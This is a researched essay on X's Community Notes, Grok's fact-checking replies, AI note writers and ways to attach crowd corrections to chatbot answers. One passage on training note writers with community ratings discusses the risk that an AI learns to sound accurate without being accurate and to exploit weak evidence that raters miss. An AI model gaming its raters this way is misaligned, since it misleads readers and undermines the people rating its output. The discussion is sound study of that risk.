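Some notes are hidden for good reason, and a post can attract several notes when it needs only one. About 13% of posts with at least one note display one, which is slightly higher than the share of all notes that are shown. Wojcik and colleagues also deliberately set a high threshold for showing notes. They considered it worse to show a bad note than to withhold a good one, because a bad note could damage both the community and the company's reputation.

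Even so, the software hides most notes because they have too few ratings from a mixed group, not because raters found them poor. A contributor who carefully explains the Davis guideline will probably never reach the landlord's followers.

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether this puts people off writing. They compared first-time authors whose notes scored just above 0.40 with those whose notes scored just below, since luck largely decides which side such notes fall on. Publication seemed to make authors 9.6 percentage points more likely to write again, but the true effect could be anywhere from −3.3 to 23.5 points. When a fault briefly hid all notes in May 2025, the number of active contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Many people therefore kept contributing, though some may not have noticed the fault.

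Community Notes loses many of its writers. Only 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024 were still writing a year later, down from 40% of those who started in the second half of 2023. About 40,000 people write at least one note in a typical month, compared with more than 250,000 monthly editors on Wikipedia. As on the breast cancer mailing list, a few regulars contribute a large share, and the top 1% of writers have written 36% of the helpful notes since 2024.

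A published note can also disappear. Columbia Journalism Review describes one that became visible about three hours after its author proposed it. Shadow of Ezra, the account that wrote the misleading post, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down. About a day later, the note went back to needing more ratings. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, though the note might have lost its status anyway. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that this account and another had made at least twenty similar appeals.

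Bridging gives some protection against such campaigns, because ratings from people with the same viewpoint add little to a note's score. But Goyal and colleagues point out that the software treats new raters as neutral until it has enough of their ratings, and that neutral raters have the most influence on the score. People who join for a campaign might therefore have more influence than long-standing partisans.

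### Subjects that divide people

Notes are least likely to appear on subjects where the two sides rarely agree. Augenstein and colleagues report that notes on contentious political issues rarely reach a consensus, so a correction can stay hidden even when the facts are clear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue in the title of a 2026 paper that the system undermoderates polarising content "by design".

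Contributors also avoid writing notes on some political posts. Among posts for which X users had requested notes, 42.4% of those that never received one were political, compared with 32.4% of those that did. Contributors wrote more often about posts from Republicans, while users requested notes more often on posts from Democrats. Both groups' choices may partly reflect which posts were misleading, as well as any bias.

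Defenders of bridging can argue that a correction only one side accepts won't persuade the people who most need it. In one survey, half of Americans and 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers are biased. A note on a divisive election claim might do more harm than good if half its readers took it as further proof of bias. This is a good argument for caution about disputed interpretations, but a weaker one for claims anybody can look up, such as a polling date.

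The effort of checking a note can hold it back, as can a lack of agreement. Wack, Warren and Alam found in a 2026 study, cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, that contributors were less likely to rate notes on claims that take more effort to research. This would count against note B, because checking it means finding and reading a city guideline, while anyone can react to note A immediately.

### When raters approve a bad note

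The notes that appear are often accurate. In one study that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite, medical professionals reviewed 205 notes about COVID-19 and judged 97% of them accurate. That result may not hold for subjects with fewer reliable sources.

Wu and colleagues applied a stricter test, using AI models to check whether health notes cited relevant evidence, represented it correctly and helped the reader. Only 73% of the notes that contributors had rated helpful met all three criteria. They think raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy, and so might approve a note that overstates or misreads its source. The 27% that failed weren't necessarily inaccurate, since an accurate note could fail for being unhelpful, and the AI models will have made some mistakes.

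Many good notes depend on research that somebody else paid for. Contributors often cite professional fact-checkers, news organisations and Wikipedia. Vu and Saling mention a report in which Maldita, a European fact-checking organisation, found that notes linking to a fact-checker were more likely to appear and appeared sooner. Maldita has an interest in that conclusion, but the finding fits the other evidence that volunteers work best when they can point to a source readers already trust.

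### No notes for true posts

Contributors can argue that a post doesn't need correcting by writing a "No Note Needed" note. Other contributors can read and rate it, but X never publishes these notes. If the landlord had posted the correct rule and an angry tenant had called it a lie, contributors could have kept a false note from appearing, but they couldn't have told readers that they had checked the post and found it right.

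Defenders might answer that notes on every true post would clutter X and make people pay less attention to corrections. Contributors also have limited time, and a false post without a note does more damage than a true one. But Vu and Saling found that people's belief in true claims rose from about 74% to 79% on average after they saw a fact-check confirming them, so confirmations may have some value when readers are unsure.

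The lack of confirmations also makes a post without a note hard to interpret. The post may be true, contributors may have missed it, or a proposed note may still need ratings from the other side. Allen and colleagues warn of an "implied truth effect", in which readers assume that a claim without a warning has passed a check. That is a poor assumption on X because most posts never get a note.

### Other platforms

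Several larger platforms have adopted the idea. YouTube began a pilot in June 2024. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. TikTok launched a version called Footnotes that April. Meta said its previous system was biased and suppressed acceptable political comment. Fact-checkers dispute this and point to the regular reviews of their impartiality.

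Meta says its contributors must be at least 18 and have an account at least six months old. As on X, a note appears only if people with a range of perspectives agree that it helps. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, contributors can also agree to add a note to identical or nearly identical posts in the same app. That could partly make up for a late note, since one correction would reach later copies of the same claim. The person who posted gets a notification but can't remove the note.

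A community note on Meta's platforms has weaker consequences than a professional fact-check used to have. Augenstein and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Meta's algorithms previously did not promote posts that fact-checkers had labelled false or misleading, but that posts with community notes faced no such restriction. A note can therefore have an effect only by influencing the people who read it.

It is hard to tell how well the newer systems at Meta, YouTube and TikTok are working, because nobody has produced figures for them comparable to those for X. X publishes its code and ratings data, which is how outside researchers discovered that nine in ten notes go unseen. Goyal and colleagues describe this openness as unique among content moderation systems. AI systems have since started writing notes on X alongside the volunteers.

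## What happened on X when AI began to answer and write the fact-checks?

X offers the best available test of what happens when an AI assistant is introduced where a crowd already corrects people. On 7 March 2025, xAI's assistant Grok began answering questions in X's public threads, so readers could get a fact-check without volunteers. Community Notes, X's volunteer fact-checking system, was then four years old. Six months later, X let AI systems write notes too.

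### Asking Grok under a post

Someone who doubts the landlord's post about repainting can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok posts an answer underneath, where other readers can see it and object. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues counted 1,555,275 such requests in English between February and September 2025, including requests to a similar account run by the AI search company Perplexity. Some people ask only to mock the person who posted.

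Few people see Grok's answers. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X. Grok's typical reply got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. A reader who knew the Davis guideline could correct Grok in public, as on a forum, but with so few views, that reader will probably never see the mistake.

### Grok and Community Notes on the same posts

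Wack and Warren took a random tenth of the replies from January and February 2026 that used phrases such as "is this true" to ask Grok to check something. They excluded deleted posts and posts that were replies, which left 29,294 posts. They looked up each one in the Community Notes data released that October.

| | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30,390 answers recovered for 36,675 requests | 15.6% of posts had a note and 3.3% displayed one |
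| Typical delay | 59 seconds after the request | 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, for displayed notes |
| Sources | 30.4% of answers named or linked to one | X requires every note to cite one |

The gap in coverage comes partly from how the researchers chose the posts. Somebody had asked Grok about every one of them, so Grok's coverage was bound to be high. Many of the posts also didn't need correcting. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Notes appeared on 7.0% of the posts it judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. The sample also excluded deleted posts, which may hide some successful notes, since people often delete a post after it gets one.

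The delay has a similar problem, because readers have little reason to ask Grok about a post that already carries a correction. The sample therefore leaves out many of the cases where a volunteer's note appeared first. Of the posts that eventually displayed a note, only 5.7% were already showing one when the first person asked Grok. Even so, most people who asked had no note to read at the time, and an answer within a minute is useful to someone deciding whether to share a post.

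Grok can also tell people that a post is true, whereas X doesn't display notes that do so. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes vouching for posts in the sample, and raters marked these helpful more often than notes calling a post misleading (60.6% of ratings compared with 50.0%). If half the posts that people doubt are accurate, a system that displays only objections leaves many questions unanswered.

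Grok's weak sourcing makes its answers hard to check. In 59.8% of answers it referred vaguely to reports or searches, and in another 9.8% it gave no evidence. A tenant who reads that "reports confirm" the landlord's claim has no source to look up, but a note that links to the Davis guideline lets the tenant read the rule.

### How often is Grok right?

Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. According to Wack and Warren's account of the September 2026 version of the study, Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. With 188 posts, the 1.4-point difference could easily be due to chance. Another professional would probably have matched the three only about as often as Grok did, so the 57.9% figure doesn't mean that Grok was wrong about 42% of the posts.

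An earlier version of the study, *@Grok Is This True?*, used 100 posts and found a wider gap, 54.5% compared with 64.0%. The Grok that answered on X also agreed with fact-checkers less often than the versions available through the API, so the model's ability may not have been the main limit. The later figures describe Grok-3, which newer models have since replaced.

Checking Grok's verdicts with a second AI provides only a little reassurance. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model check a sample of the same posts, and its verdicts matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones. But both AIs can make the same error. In June 2025, a false claim spread that flight-tracking data showed China sending military aid to Iran by cargo plane. Both Grok's and Perplexity's accounts on X confirmed it, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources.

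The earlier version of the study by Renault and colleagues included an experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other research, but Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew the answer came from Grok. On X, people who ask Grok for a fact-check are also much more likely to be Republicans, while those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. So the two sides may end up trusting different AI fact-checkers, a split that bridging was meant to avoid.

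### Did Grok replace the volunteers?

Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used activity in the three months before Grok's launch to project what would have happened without it, according to the publication Indicator. They found statistically significant declines over the next three months in note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings. Their estimate amounts to:

effect of Grok = actual activity − projected activity

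The projection may be wrong for reasons unrelated to Grok. In the Stack Overflow study, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues could subtract changes on sites where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute. A trend line alone has no such comparison, so anything else that reduced activity that spring will look like an effect of Grok. The fault that briefly hid all notes in May 2025, for example, falls within those three months.

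Community Notes had other problems before Grok arrived. The share of notes that X published fell from a peak of 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% by May 2025, according to an earlier Indicator article. Writers whose notes aren't published are probably less likely to continue. A projection can allow for a steady decline, but three months of data may not be enough to detect one that is speeding up.

Renault and colleagues also saw a large drop in proposed notes after Grok's launch. They suggested that AI models may substitute for Community Notes more than complement them, but acknowledged that their data couldn't show that the launch had caused the drop.

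Bobek and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Of the 69,157 posts in their sample that people had asked Grok about, only 4.9% received any note, compared with 10% of the posts that people had asked Grok to verify. Posts that drew more questions to Grok were not significantly more likely to attract requests for notes or to display a note. Bobek and colleagues therefore describe Grok as an early complement to Community Notes that works in parallel with it.

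Substitution would also produce low overlap. Suppose a volunteer sees that Grok has already answered a question about the landlord's post and decides not to write a note. The post then has an answer from Grok and no note, just as it would if no volunteer had been interested. Bobek and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether Grok affects how many notes people write or how quickly they write them.

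Some people who would have requested notes probably ask Grok instead, because an answer within a minute leaves them less reason to wait for volunteers. It is less obvious why note writers would stop. Many of them seem to want to correct their political opponents, and few of an opponent's followers will see a Grok reply that gets 44 views. Wack and Warren mention that X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers at times of high demand, so researchers might be able to test for substitution by checking whether nonsubscribers request or write more notes during those hours.

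X has since connected the two systems. When someone asks Grok whether a post is true, X can count the question as a sign that the post may need a note and pass the post to AI systems that write notes.

### How AI systems became note writers

X admitted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who run the programme, describes how an outsider's AI system qualifies. The system first submits notes that nobody rates. Software checks whether each of the latest 50 has working links, avoids abusive language, and addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. If enough pass, human contributors start to see the AI's notes, with a label, and rate them like any others. AI systems cannot rate notes.

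A successful writer may submit more notes each day. The limit depends mainly on a hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) ÷ all notes

The hit rate leaves out notes that too few people have rated. An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% can write 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can write the maximum of 500. People's notes have a hit rate of only 1.4%, the difference between the 10.4% rated helpful and the 9.0% rated unhelpful. X gives AI writers only its shortest list of posts to work on unless their hit rate is at least 5%. By June 2026, 65 accounts had begun the process, 32 had published notes for rating and 19 were still active.

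One AI writer, randomly named Zesty Walnut Grackle, was the most prolific contributor within weeks. It had written 1,143 notes since 1 September, according to Mantzarlis (2025) in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*. By May 2026, eight AI writers were producing half of all visible notes. In October, DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* that X itself ran the accounts behind most of the published notes. Six of those accounts use a program called the Community Writer and produced more than 90% of all AI-written notes in September. Indicator's description of the AI writers in May, as the work of a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, was therefore mostly wrong.

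| Period | Writers | Share of displayed notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | All AI writers | 11% | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | All AI writers | About 18% | Indicator |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI writers | 50.3% | Indicator |
| 2–29 June 2026 | Community Writer | 52% | Miller and colleagues |
| September 2026 | Community Writer's six accounts | 55% | DiResta |

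In June, the Community Writer also produced 41% of all proposed notes, including the ones that readers never saw.

The software rejects most posts and drafts before submission. A small model first predicts which posts could earn a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research each selected post and draft notes, and other models check the drafts. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful, another looks for mistakes that raters have recently marked down, and a third compares images in the post with screenshots of the cited source. Over four weeks in June, X's longest list supplied 682,889 posts. The software kept 116,649 of them, drafted notes for 76,787 and submitted notes on 8,981, and raters approved notes on 946.

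### Do raters prefer AI notes?

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. But X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the human notes usually came first and collected more ratings (a median of 51, compared with 22 for the AI notes). X's software gives lower scores to notes with few ratings, even when the ratings are good.

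Li and Bakker therefore looked at 108,169 individual ratings. They scored "helpful" as 100, "somewhat helpful" as 50 and "not helpful" as 0, then estimated how much higher the AI notes scored. The difference was about 10 points among raters near the political centre, slightly less among left-leaning raters and only about 1 point among right-leaning raters. This is still a good result for bridging.

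Another comparison used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes scored slightly higher on X's scale (0.21 compared with 0.18), a statistically significant difference. A slightly larger share of them would have reached the 0.40 needed for display, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Raters tended to find the AI's language more neutral and its sources better. The AI did especially well on posts about health and conspiracy theories, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. This fits the idea that it is most useful when good sources already exist. The study measured raters' preferences and didn't independently check whether the notes were true.

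R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a think tank's study of seven months of data, found that AI writers also used volunteers' time more efficiently. Raters submitted 304 ratings for each successful AI note, compared with 908 for each successful human note. AI writers may be more efficient partly because they choose easier posts, since a note on a bitterly disputed claim can collect hundreds of ratings and still fail. Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary.

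### Mistakes and missing notes

Human raters can't stop every bad note from spreading, because contributors see notes before anyone has approved them. In autumn 2025, Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote a false note about the No Kings protests against President Trump, and people shared a screenshot of it before enough contributors had rated it. An editor at NewsGuard told Columbia Journalism Review that she couldn't remember this happening with a Community Note before. A reader who sees the screenshot may not realise that the note is only a proposal.

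An AI writer may also fail to find the facts. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a bot that DiResta built to write notes on election rumours, which she approves before submitting. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official has already published. When a rumour is about something that has just happened, somebody who knows the circumstances must first investigate, and on election day the officials who could explain are busy running the election. A local landlord or tenant could similarly find facts that an AI would miss if it couldn't open the City of Davis website.

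Even a well-sourced note can fail to appear. When influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, both people and AI systems wrote notes on the claim. None passed the rating process, even though the Associated Press, the state governor and law enforcement officials had disputed the allegations.

This was part of a wider failure. In October 2026, NewsGuard found that X had displayed no note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the midterm elections (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). By then AI was writing most of the displayed notes. Election claims are an especially hard test for bridging, so the figure doesn't describe Community Notes as a whole. AI has made notes easier to write, but people still have to agree on them, and DiResta reports that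 the share of all notes still waiting for enough ratings has changed little in three years.

### Does it matter who writes the notes?

Li, De and colleagues (2025) argued for AI writers in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, before X admitted them. They say people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, not who drafts them. If contributors with different views still decide which notes appear, a note about repainting should be as legitimate from a machine as from a tenant. Three of them worked on Community Notes at X and so had an interest in the idea, but it is reasonable. Wikipedia readers, for example, seldom care who wrote a sentence as long as other editors could remove it.

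Li and colleagues also proposed using ratings to train the AI writers, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A model first learns to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a note. Software combines those predictions into an estimate of the score X's bridging system would give the note. The AI writer then drafts many notes and learns to produce more like the ones with high predicted scores.

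In the repainting example, training would push the writer towards note B, which most tenants and most landlords approved. The writer might even learn to write, "Rules on repainting vary, so check your lease," which would offend nobody and barely help the tenant. Li and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research.

They give more attention to a worse possibility, that the AI will learn to sound accurate without being accurate. Raters already approve some notes with poor evidence, as Wu and colleagues found with health notes. An AI trained on those ratings could learn which kinds of weak evidence raters tend to miss. As one remedy, they suggest having two AIs debate a note's merits before people rate it.

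X has put much of the proposal into practice. One of the Community Writer's two versions of Grok was specially trained on Community Notes data, including what people had found helpful. Another program tracks the ratings of each submitted note and may delete the note after as few as three ratings if it seems unlikely to succeed. Volunteers therefore spend less time rating hopeless notes, but the program's prediction sometimes replaces their verdict.

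The raters can therefore still reject anything X's software writes, but they have less influence over which corrections get written. DiResta argues that X has taken back much of the power it meant to give to users. Miller and colleagues reply in effect that the Community Writer obeys the same rules as every other AI writer and that its code is public. DiResta objects that outsiders can't afford to compete. X's engineers can use Grok and search X's posts for free, while others must pay. The six accounts drafted about 240,000 notes in June. About 9% of the notes these accounts submit succeed, which is similar to other leading AI writers and worse than some of the most prolific people.

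X is also testing notes that people and AI write together. According to the technology site mashdigi, Grok writes a draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the system decides whether to update the text. This process is closer to a Wikipedia talk page than voting alone is, because a landlord could ask for an exception for damaged walls instead of rejecting the whole note. As on Grokipedia, an AI decides which suggestions to accept, but on X contributors can then rate the result.

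### Will the volunteers stay?

Li and colleagues worried that people would lose interest in writing notes if AI did it faster, whereas Miller and colleagues present the AI's work as an addition to what people write. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between early September 2025 and late September 2026, and in June, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues take the lack of human proposals to mean that contributors saw the AI's note and felt no need to offer another. But these posts would also lack human proposals if the AI had written its notes before people who would otherwise have written their own.

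AI appears to have replaced some human notes. For every 100 notes X displayed per day before AI writers arrived, it displayed 186 a year later. If the Community Writer's accounts wrote 55% of those, everyone else wrote about 84, including some from other AI systems. X therefore displayed at least 16% fewer human-written notes than a year earlier. The estimate is rough because the figures cover slightly different weeks, and some of the fall might have happened without AI, since the programme was already losing writers.

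People still write notes on posts that AI misses. In June, 30% of posts with a displayed note had no proposal from an AI writer, and Miller and colleagues observe that people do well on topics that change quickly or require nuance. Volunteers who stop writing may also stop rating. X would then have fewer people to approve the Community Writer's notes, and fewer helpfulness ratings from people with different views to train it on.

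## Could other people attach corrections to chatbot answers?

Community Notes depend on many people seeing the same text. Contributors on X read the same post as everyone else, and later readers see the note underneath it. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025), a review of such systems, describes them as features that show context from a crowd alongside social media posts. An assistant writes its answer for one user, who probably reads it once, so a note on it would have no later readers.

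A note therefore has to attach to something more public than an individual answer, such as a conversation that a user has shared, a claim that recurs in many answers, a standard answer to a common question, or a source that answers cite.

### Shared conversations and public replies

Most assistants let people create a link to a copy of a conversation. The company stores the copy, and anyone with the link can open it. Comments could appear beside it, as on a forum. This approach gives up the most privacy, because the copy includes whatever the tenant typed about the landlord, the child and the marker pen. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an option that let search engines list shared ChatGPT conversations, after personal details appeared in search results. Few later tenants would also find the link.

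Contributors on X already write notes on posts that rely on ChatGPT's answers. In one note, a contributor warned that ChatGPT's responses are not evidence that a claim is true or false (Birdwatch Archive, 2023). In another, a contributor pointed out that users can steer ChatGPT with prompts that a screenshot leaves out (Birdwatch Archive, 2025). Both notes are general warnings about ChatGPT and don't correct any particular answer.

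Grok's replies on X are easier to correct, since they are public from the start and contributors can write notes on them as on any other post. But notes on replies are extremely rare. Wack and Warren found 5,384 replies that people had asked Grok to check, and only one displayed a note. They didn't count notes on Grok's own answers, but these answers are also replies and typically have very few readers.

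In November 2025, OpenAI launched group chats in ChatGPT, where up to 20 people share one conversation with the assistant. The tenant could invite two flatmates and a cousin who rents out a house, and the cousin could object as soon as the assistant promised the full $900. Only the group can see what the tenant types there. This is real peer correction, but it doesn't help the next tenant, and tenants who invite their friends may hear mostly from other tenants.

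### Claims that recur

A note could instead be attached to a claim wherever it appears. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, tested whether notes from X would also fit posts on Bluesky, a rival social network. They collected notes that contributors had rated helpful on English-language posts from one week in May 2026 and excluded those that depended on a particular account or image, which left 340 distinct claims. Two of the researchers then judged 11,900 pairings of a claim with a Bluesky post. Over two weeks, 140 of the claims (41.2%) appeared in at least one Bluesky post, and half of those appeared in three or more.

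They also built software to find the matches, which works in three stages:

1. It discards posts that have little in common with any claim that has a note, first by comparing words and then by comparing meaning.
2. For each remaining post, it picks the three notes closest in meaning.
3. A language model reads each pair and decides whether the note would help prevent a reader of the post from being misled.

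In a fresh sample of 1.8 million posts, 72.6% of the matches the researchers checked were right. In the original sample, the software found a suitable note for 70.1% of the posts known to need one. That figure is probably too high for Bluesky as a whole, because the researchers had found those posts with similar search methods. The models cost about $151 per million posts.

Arora and colleagues turned the software into CrossNote, a prototype that posts the matching note as a reply on Bluesky. They run it only occasionally and measured how well it matches notes, but not how readers respond. X itself has a simpler feature that can show a note about an image or video on other posts that contain the same one.

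To do this for an assistant, a company would store a library of approved notes and scan each answer for the claims those notes address. Other users would see the notes but not the answers. Software already scans some private messages in bulk. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts a sample of users' messages into 53 categories. But a record of who saw which note could reveal a user's illness or legal dispute. Arora and colleagues warn that matching across platforms could also help someone monitor speakers or censor a viewpoint.

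Longterm Wiki's *Community Notes for Everything* suggests protecting private messages by turning each one into a hash, a short code that doesn't reveal the text, and looking up the code in a database of notes. Ordinary hashes would work for a rumour that people forward word for word, but not for an assistant's answers, because changing one word produces a completely different code and no two answers about repainting are worded the same. An app could instead download the notes and match them on the tenant's phone, though this would limit the size of the collection of notes and of the model that checks each match.

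### Standard answers and cited sources

A company could publish one answer to a common question and let people comment on it. The company would have to store the answer and every revision, and anyone could read both. Users would give up little privacy if the company published a question only after many people had asked it and removed names and addresses first.

Question-and-answer sites come close to this. Quora has put AI answers on the same pages as human ones, so readers can compare them and post a better answer. Mistakes can still spread before anyone catches them. In 2023, Google's search results repeated an AI answer from Quora that eggs can be melted. Grokipedia also lets readers suggest edits to a standard text, though only xAI's system can accept them.

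Notes on cited sources give up the least privacy. The database would store each note with the web address and version of the page it refers to, and the assistant's software would only have to check which links an answer contains. A note on the old newspaper column about paint could say that the column predates the current Davis guideline. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, similarly proposes public databases in which people endorse or object to commonly cited sources. Forethought expects answers to be easy to trace to their sources when the assistant retrieves documents before it writes, and suggests giving little trust to answers without sources.

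However, a note on a source can't help if the assistant has misread a good source or never found it. The tenant whose answer leaves out the Davis guideline would see no note about it.

### Notes on everything

Forethought's most ambitious idea in this area is "community notes for everything", which would show readers a small card with context and links beside a doubtful claim on any website. AI systems would write the notes, and classifiers would predict which ones a broad majority of readers would find helpful, so a note could appear before anybody had rated it. Readers' actual ratings would then serve as a check on the predictions.

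Forethought estimates that deciding whether a tweet needs a note and writing one would cost between $0.01 and $0.10. That is trivial for a post with thousands of readers, but Forethought acknowledges that it might be too expensive to do separately for each reader. A private chatbot answer has only one reader. Matching an existing note costs at least 60 times less at the price that Arora and colleagues report, although chatbot answers are longer than posts and so would cost more to check.

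Private answers also undermine the check on the classifiers, because a varied group of readers can't rate a note that only one person sees. The system then becomes a critic model that predicts how popular its own notes would be. It would still need human ratings, such as ratings of notes on a shared question.

The programmer Simon Willison had already proposed showing tips inside the chat window in 2023, because a warning at the bottom of the screen did too little to prepare people for ChatGPT's mistakes. His example was a reply in which ChatGPT claimed to have double-checked that a court case existed, though it had no access to legal databases. The same tip could appear with every reply of that kind without anyone reading the conversation.

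| Design | Who would see the correction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on Grok's public replies | Anyone reading the thread | Possible now, apparently rare |
| Group chats with ChatGPT | Up to 20 members | Working product |
| AI answers on Quora's question pages | Anyone reading the page | Working product |
| X's notes on matching images and videos | Anyone who sees a copy | In use |
| CrossNote | People on Bluesky | Prototype, run occasionally |
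| Forethought's notes for everything | Anyone with the tool in their browser | Sketch |
| Hashed matching of private messages | The person in the chat | Untested idea |

Researchers have tested how notes affect people reading social media posts, but nobody appears to have published a test of crowd-written notes beside private chatbot answers.

### How a note could reach the next tenant

Suppose thousands of people ask an assistant whether a landlord can charge for repainting. The assistant's software detects the repeated question, removes personal details, groups the questions by state and city, and publishes a general version for the city of Davis with a typical answer. The answer explains wear and tear and says that the landlord can charge for the paint's remaining life.

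A lawyer sees the page and proposes a note linking to the City of Davis guideline, under which tenants typically owe nothing for repainting after two years. A tenant who once lost this argument suggests adding "unless you damaged the walls". Landlords and tenants then rate the combined note. As on X, the software would publish it only if both groups found it helpful. To tell the groups apart, the software would first need enough of their past ratings on housing.

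The next tenant in Davis asks about $900 and gets an answer with the note beside it, in a conversation that no lawyer or landlord sees. The tenant's question includes the city and the three-year stay, so the assistant's software can tell that the note is relevant. The tenant reads the exception, remembers the marker pen and asks about the marked wall.

The software will sometimes choose the wrong people. If 1,000 tenants who need this note ask in a year, and matching works as well as it did on Bluesky, about 700 of them would see the note, and so would about 264 people who shouldn't. In one mistake that Arora and colleagues describe, a Bluesky post complained about "that guy" without naming him, and the model took his identity from the note it was supposed to be checking. In the same way, software might attach the Davis note to a question from a tenant who hadn't named a city.

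A well-written note does less harm when it reaches someone it doesn't apply to. If it opens with "In Davis", a tenant in Sacramento can ignore it, whereas a vague objection from a critic model might have made that tenant doubt a correct answer.

### Are there enough raters?

The main constraint is getting enough ratings. Wack and Warren report that contributors wrote 3,133,544 Community Notes and submitted 235,338,530 ratings between January 2021 and 1 October 2026, or about 75 ratings per note and 114,000 ratings a day.

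People were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a guide by the marketing company Superlines, lists this as the latest daily figure OpenAI has disclosed. The number is probably much higher now, because ChatGPT grew from about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 to more than 1 billion by August 2026, and OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. This count also excludes messages to other assistants.

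Even with the old figure, one answer in a million comes to 2,500 answers a day. If each needed one note with 75 ratings, raters would have to supply 187,500 ratings a day, about 1.6 times the average for Community Notes.

That assumes every note earns helpful status. Only 267,538 of the notes on X did, so contributors submitted about 880 ratings for each helpful note. At that rate, 2,500 new helpful notes a day would take 2.2 million ratings a day, 19 times what Community Notes collects. If 2% of chatbot answers are wrong, those notes would reach one wrong answer in 20,000.

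Reusing notes changes the calculation:

ratings per day = corrected answers per day × ratings per successful note ÷ answers that each note reaches

| Answers that each note reaches | Ratings needed per day | Compared with Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200,000 | 19 times as many |
| 10 | 220,000 | 1.9 times as many |
| 100 | 22,000 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 2,200 | 2% |

The 880 is a rough guide. Many ratings arrive after a note has already qualified, and some go to notes that vouch for posts, and those notes can't succeed. AI-written notes have needed only about a third as many ratings. But Arora and colleagues found that raters on X aren't keeping up with the notes they already have. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of submitted notes rose by 59% while the number of ratings stayed about the same, so ratings per note fell by 35%.

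People therefore can't write a new note for each answer, but notes on common questions seem feasible. A note about antibiotics and colds might reach thousands of people a week. The note for Davis might reach only a few dozen a month, but over a couple of years that would still be enough readers to justify writing it. Only the companies know how often people ask questions similar enough for one note to fit them all.

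### Late notes and old notes

A note on X typically appears 18.1 hours after the post, according to research that Arora and colleagues cite. The tenant reads the assistant's answer within a minute, so a note will almost always come too late for the first person to ask.

People who ask later don't have to wait, because the note already exists. On Bluesky, 47.8% of the matching posts appeared after contributors on X had approved a note on the same claim. For two-thirds of the others, the note was ready within a day. An assistant could also add the note to the first tenant's conversation and send an alert. This would help in a deposit dispute, which can last for weeks, but not someone who asked which mushrooms to put in tonight's dinner.

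Notes can also go out of date. Nobody on X has to update a note when the facts change, and a note about repainting could stay up after the guideline it cites has been replaced. Arora and colleagues suggest estimating how long each note will stay valid and checking its sources again before reuse. Software can do part of this. The bot described in nathanpmyoung's *World's First AI Community Note* opens the page a note cites and drops the note if the page doesn't support it. The same check could be repeated every month.

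### Manipulation and missing context

People would have more reason to manipulate a note beside a standard answer than a note under one post. Landlords' associations would want to influence the note about repainting, and mattress companies the one about mattresses. Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bao Tran Truong and others, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. Requiring agreement between opposing groups helps, though it works poorly if one group doesn't know that the question exists. The company running the chatbot could also choose each note's raters at random, like jurors, so that a campaign couldn't send its supporters to a particular note. It would also need to publish how often each note appeared, because outsiders can't watch private chats for abuse.

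Raters also lack the user's context. "Demand the full $900" is good advice if the tenant has said that the walls are spotless, but bad advice if the chatbot never asked about them. Even with public posts in front of them, the two researchers who checked the fresh Bluesky sample initially agreed on only 74.2% of the matches. In 13 of their 48 disagreements, one of them had misread something or missed a detail. A general statement about Davis with its exceptions written out is easier to rate than somebody else's conversation, which is a good reason to attach notes to questions instead of answers.

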